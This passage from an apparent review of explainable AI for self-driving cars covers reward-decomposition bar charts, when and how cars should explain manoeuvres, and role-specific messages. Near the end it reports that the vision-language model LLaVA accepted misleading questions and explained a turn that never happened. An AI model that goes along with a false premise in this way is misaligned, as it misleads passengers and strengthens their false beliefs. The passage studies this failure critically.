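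*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment with simulated cars on a motorway. The cars could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers gave each car different priorities by varying the rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-most lane. A car called "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane.

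In place of heat maps, the local explanation was a bar chart of the rewards the car expected from each action. This method, reward decomposition, trains the car to estimate each type of reward *c* separately and then choose the action *a* with the highest total in situation *s*:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

An invented example shows how to read such a chart:

| Expected reward | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane | Total |
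|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 9 | 14 | 2 | **25** |
| Stay in lane | 5 | 9 | 6 | **20** |

The car moves left because it predicts 5 more points for speed and 4 more for changing lanes, which outweigh the 4 points it loses by leaving the right-most lane. This explanation is contrastive because it compares moving left with staying in lane. It is also faithful to how the car chooses between actions, because the car does add up these numbers. It doesn't explain why the car predicts that the left lane will be faster.

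Septon and colleagues showed 127 people eight scenes of each car, either selected by HIGHLIGHTS or chosen at random, with or without the bar charts. Participants judged which of two rewards had more weight for each car, or whether the two had equal weight. The bar charts significantly improved their answers. The scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS did not help overall, although they did in a parallel experiment with Pacman.

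When asked whether Fast and Furious valued speed more than changing lanes, 55% of people who saw selected clips and bar charts answered correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw random clips and bar charts, 26% of those who saw only selected clips and 18% of those who saw only random clips. People who saw only clips did no better than guessing among the three possible answers. With this number of participants, the difference between 55% and 44% is too small to show that combining local and global explanations is better than using the charts alone.

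The global explanation helped more in the Pacman experiment with heat maps, while the local one helped more on the motorway, so scope alone does not determine which explanation is more useful. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bar charts, which used the same terms as the question, may have been too well suited to the task. Participants also used eight local explanations to answer a global question about a car's priorities, and a passenger could do the same over several rides.

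The motorway experiment has two further limits. People with bar charts saw still images while the others saw videos, so the charts were not the only difference between the groups. Participants also identified the cars' priorities rather than predicting particular manoeuvres. Knowing that a car prioritises speed suggests that it will overtake often, but not whether it will overtake a particular lorry.

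Participants gave better answers with the bar charts than without them, but they were no more confident or satisfied. If Septon and colleagues had relied on these ratings alone, they would have concluded that the charts made no difference.

### When to explain, and how

The value of a message also depends on its timing. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes an experiment in which an automated car encountered events such as a swerving vehicle or a police car. The car either explained its plan before reacting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted.

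An explanation given in advance is also a prediction that the passenger can check. If the car announces that it will move left and then does so, the passenger has some evidence that its messages are reliable. But the plan may change after the announcement, as it often did in Commit2Drive. Developers could delay the message until the plan has stayed the same for a moment, but the passenger would then get less warning.

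Saying an explanation aloud takes up much of that time. At about two and a half words a second, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three seconds to say, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 80 metres. In the experiment by Koo and colleagues, the alert came about one second before the braking, so the car would have started to brake before the voice reached the word "obstacle". This may have contributed to the drivers' bad feelings about the combined message.

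People do not want an explanation of every manoeuvre. According to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, participants in *To Explain or Not to Explain* mostly agreed that near-crashes and emergencies need explaining, but saw less need in ordinary driving. Kim and colleagues suggest using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, especially if passengers feel overwhelmed. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues have since built a dataset for studying passengers' demand for explanations.

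A risk estimate would miss some moments that puzzle people. A lane change on an empty road carries little risk, yet a passenger who can't see a reason for it may want an explanation more than one who has just watched a child run into the road. And if the planner misses a hazard, a risk estimate that uses the same perception data will probably miss it too. Letting passengers ask for an explanation at any time would solve the first problem but not the second.

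The best medium depends on what the person is doing. Passengers who are reading or talking will miss a message on a screen, so Omeiza and colleagues used speech in their simulator. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a virtual driving test in which Schneider and colleagues compared light, sound, marked objects, text and vibration. People preferred light or marked objects in proactive situations, and sound and light when the car reacted to something. They were dissatisfied with text and found sound disturbing over longer periods. Passengers who are blind or deaf may be unable to use the medium most people prefer, so a car needs more than one.

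Explanations seem to help drivers take over more effectively when they are given on two types of display instead of one. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* reports this result for 82 people who took over from an automated car in a simulator. The result concerns how quickly and correctly people responded to the takeover request, not whether they understood why the car made it.

More detail can be harmful in such situations. Wang tested 39 drivers in a simulator for *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that they preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards. Preference and performance also conflicted in the experiment by Koo and colleagues, where drivers disliked the combined message but drove most safely with it.

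### One lane change, three messages

These results come from people in different roles. Koo and colleagues tested drivers who were steering, so their findings on lane keeping don't apply to a taxi passenger. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues distinguish between passengers, who have no driving duties; auxiliary drivers, who can take part in the driving; and technical staff such as developers.

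Imagine a car in the right-hand lane at 50 km/h. A delivery van has stopped 80 metres ahead, and another car is 25 metres behind in the left lane. The planner decides to move left. These invented messages could explain the decision to a passenger, a safety driver and an engineer:

| Person | When and how | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Just before the move, on a screen, with speech on request | "Moving left to pass a stopped van." |
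| Safety driver | As soon as the plan is stable, with a short tone and the car behind marked on the display | "Moving left. Car behind, 25 metres." |
| Engineer | After the drive, in a log | The planner's trajectory controlled the car, and no override or emergency braking was active. Van detected at 80 metres, speed 0. In 20 reruns without the van, the car stayed in its lane every time. With the car behind at 10 metres, it waited behind the van in 18 of 20 reruns. |

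The passenger mainly wants to know that the move is deliberate and what it is for. If the passenger then asks why the car didn't wait, the answer should compare the move with waiting. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Omeiza and colleagues, "why not" explanations improved people's understanding the most.

The safety driver can see the van and needs to know whether the planner has taken the approaching car into account. The message leaves out the reason for the move because the driver may have only two or three seconds to decide whether to intervene. The message would be misleading if the distance it gives came from the perception system but never reached the planner, so the developers would have to take that figure from the planner's inputs.

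Only the engineer's version contains evidence of what caused the lane change. The reruns without the van support the passenger's message that the car moved left "to pass a stopped van". If the car had also moved left in most of those reruns, perhaps to prepare for a turn, the message would be wrong, even if it sounded sensible. A car cannot run 20 simulations before every lane change, but a company can test in advance whether its messages are right for this type of manoeuvre and report how often they are wrong.

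Without such tests, the car could display "Moving left. Stopped van ahead," which reports the maneuver and the van without claiming that one caused the other. Many passengers would still assume that the car was moving left because of the van, so the wording alone doesn't prevent a false belief.

### Asking the car

A conversational assistant could adapt to all three people by answering their questions. Molaei and colleagues observed that people tend to ask follow-up questions, which the assistant could also answer. It could give a passenger a short answer first and more detail only on request.

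Atakishiyev and colleagues tested LLaVA, a general vision-language model, by asking it questions about a car's actions in five recorded traffic scenes. Its answers about what the car was doing and why appeared correct for ordinary questions, but it failed to give factual answers to misleading ones. A misleading question might be "Why is the car turning to the left?" when the car is turning right. A good assistant would correct the mistake, but a model that accepts the premise will explain a turn that never happened.

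Passengers may ask such questions in good faith. Someone who looks up from a phone, or who cannot see the road well, can easily be wrong about what the car just did. An assistant that accepts the mistake strengthens the passenger's false mental model, and the passenger may still find the conversation satisfying.

Even correct answers to ordinary questions would not show that an assistant like this can explain the planner. LLaVA had the recorded images and the question, but it was not connected to a driving system. It could describe a pedestrian on a crossing and infer that a car would stop, as any passenger could. To give the planner's reasons, an assistant would at least need access to the planner's inputs and decisions.
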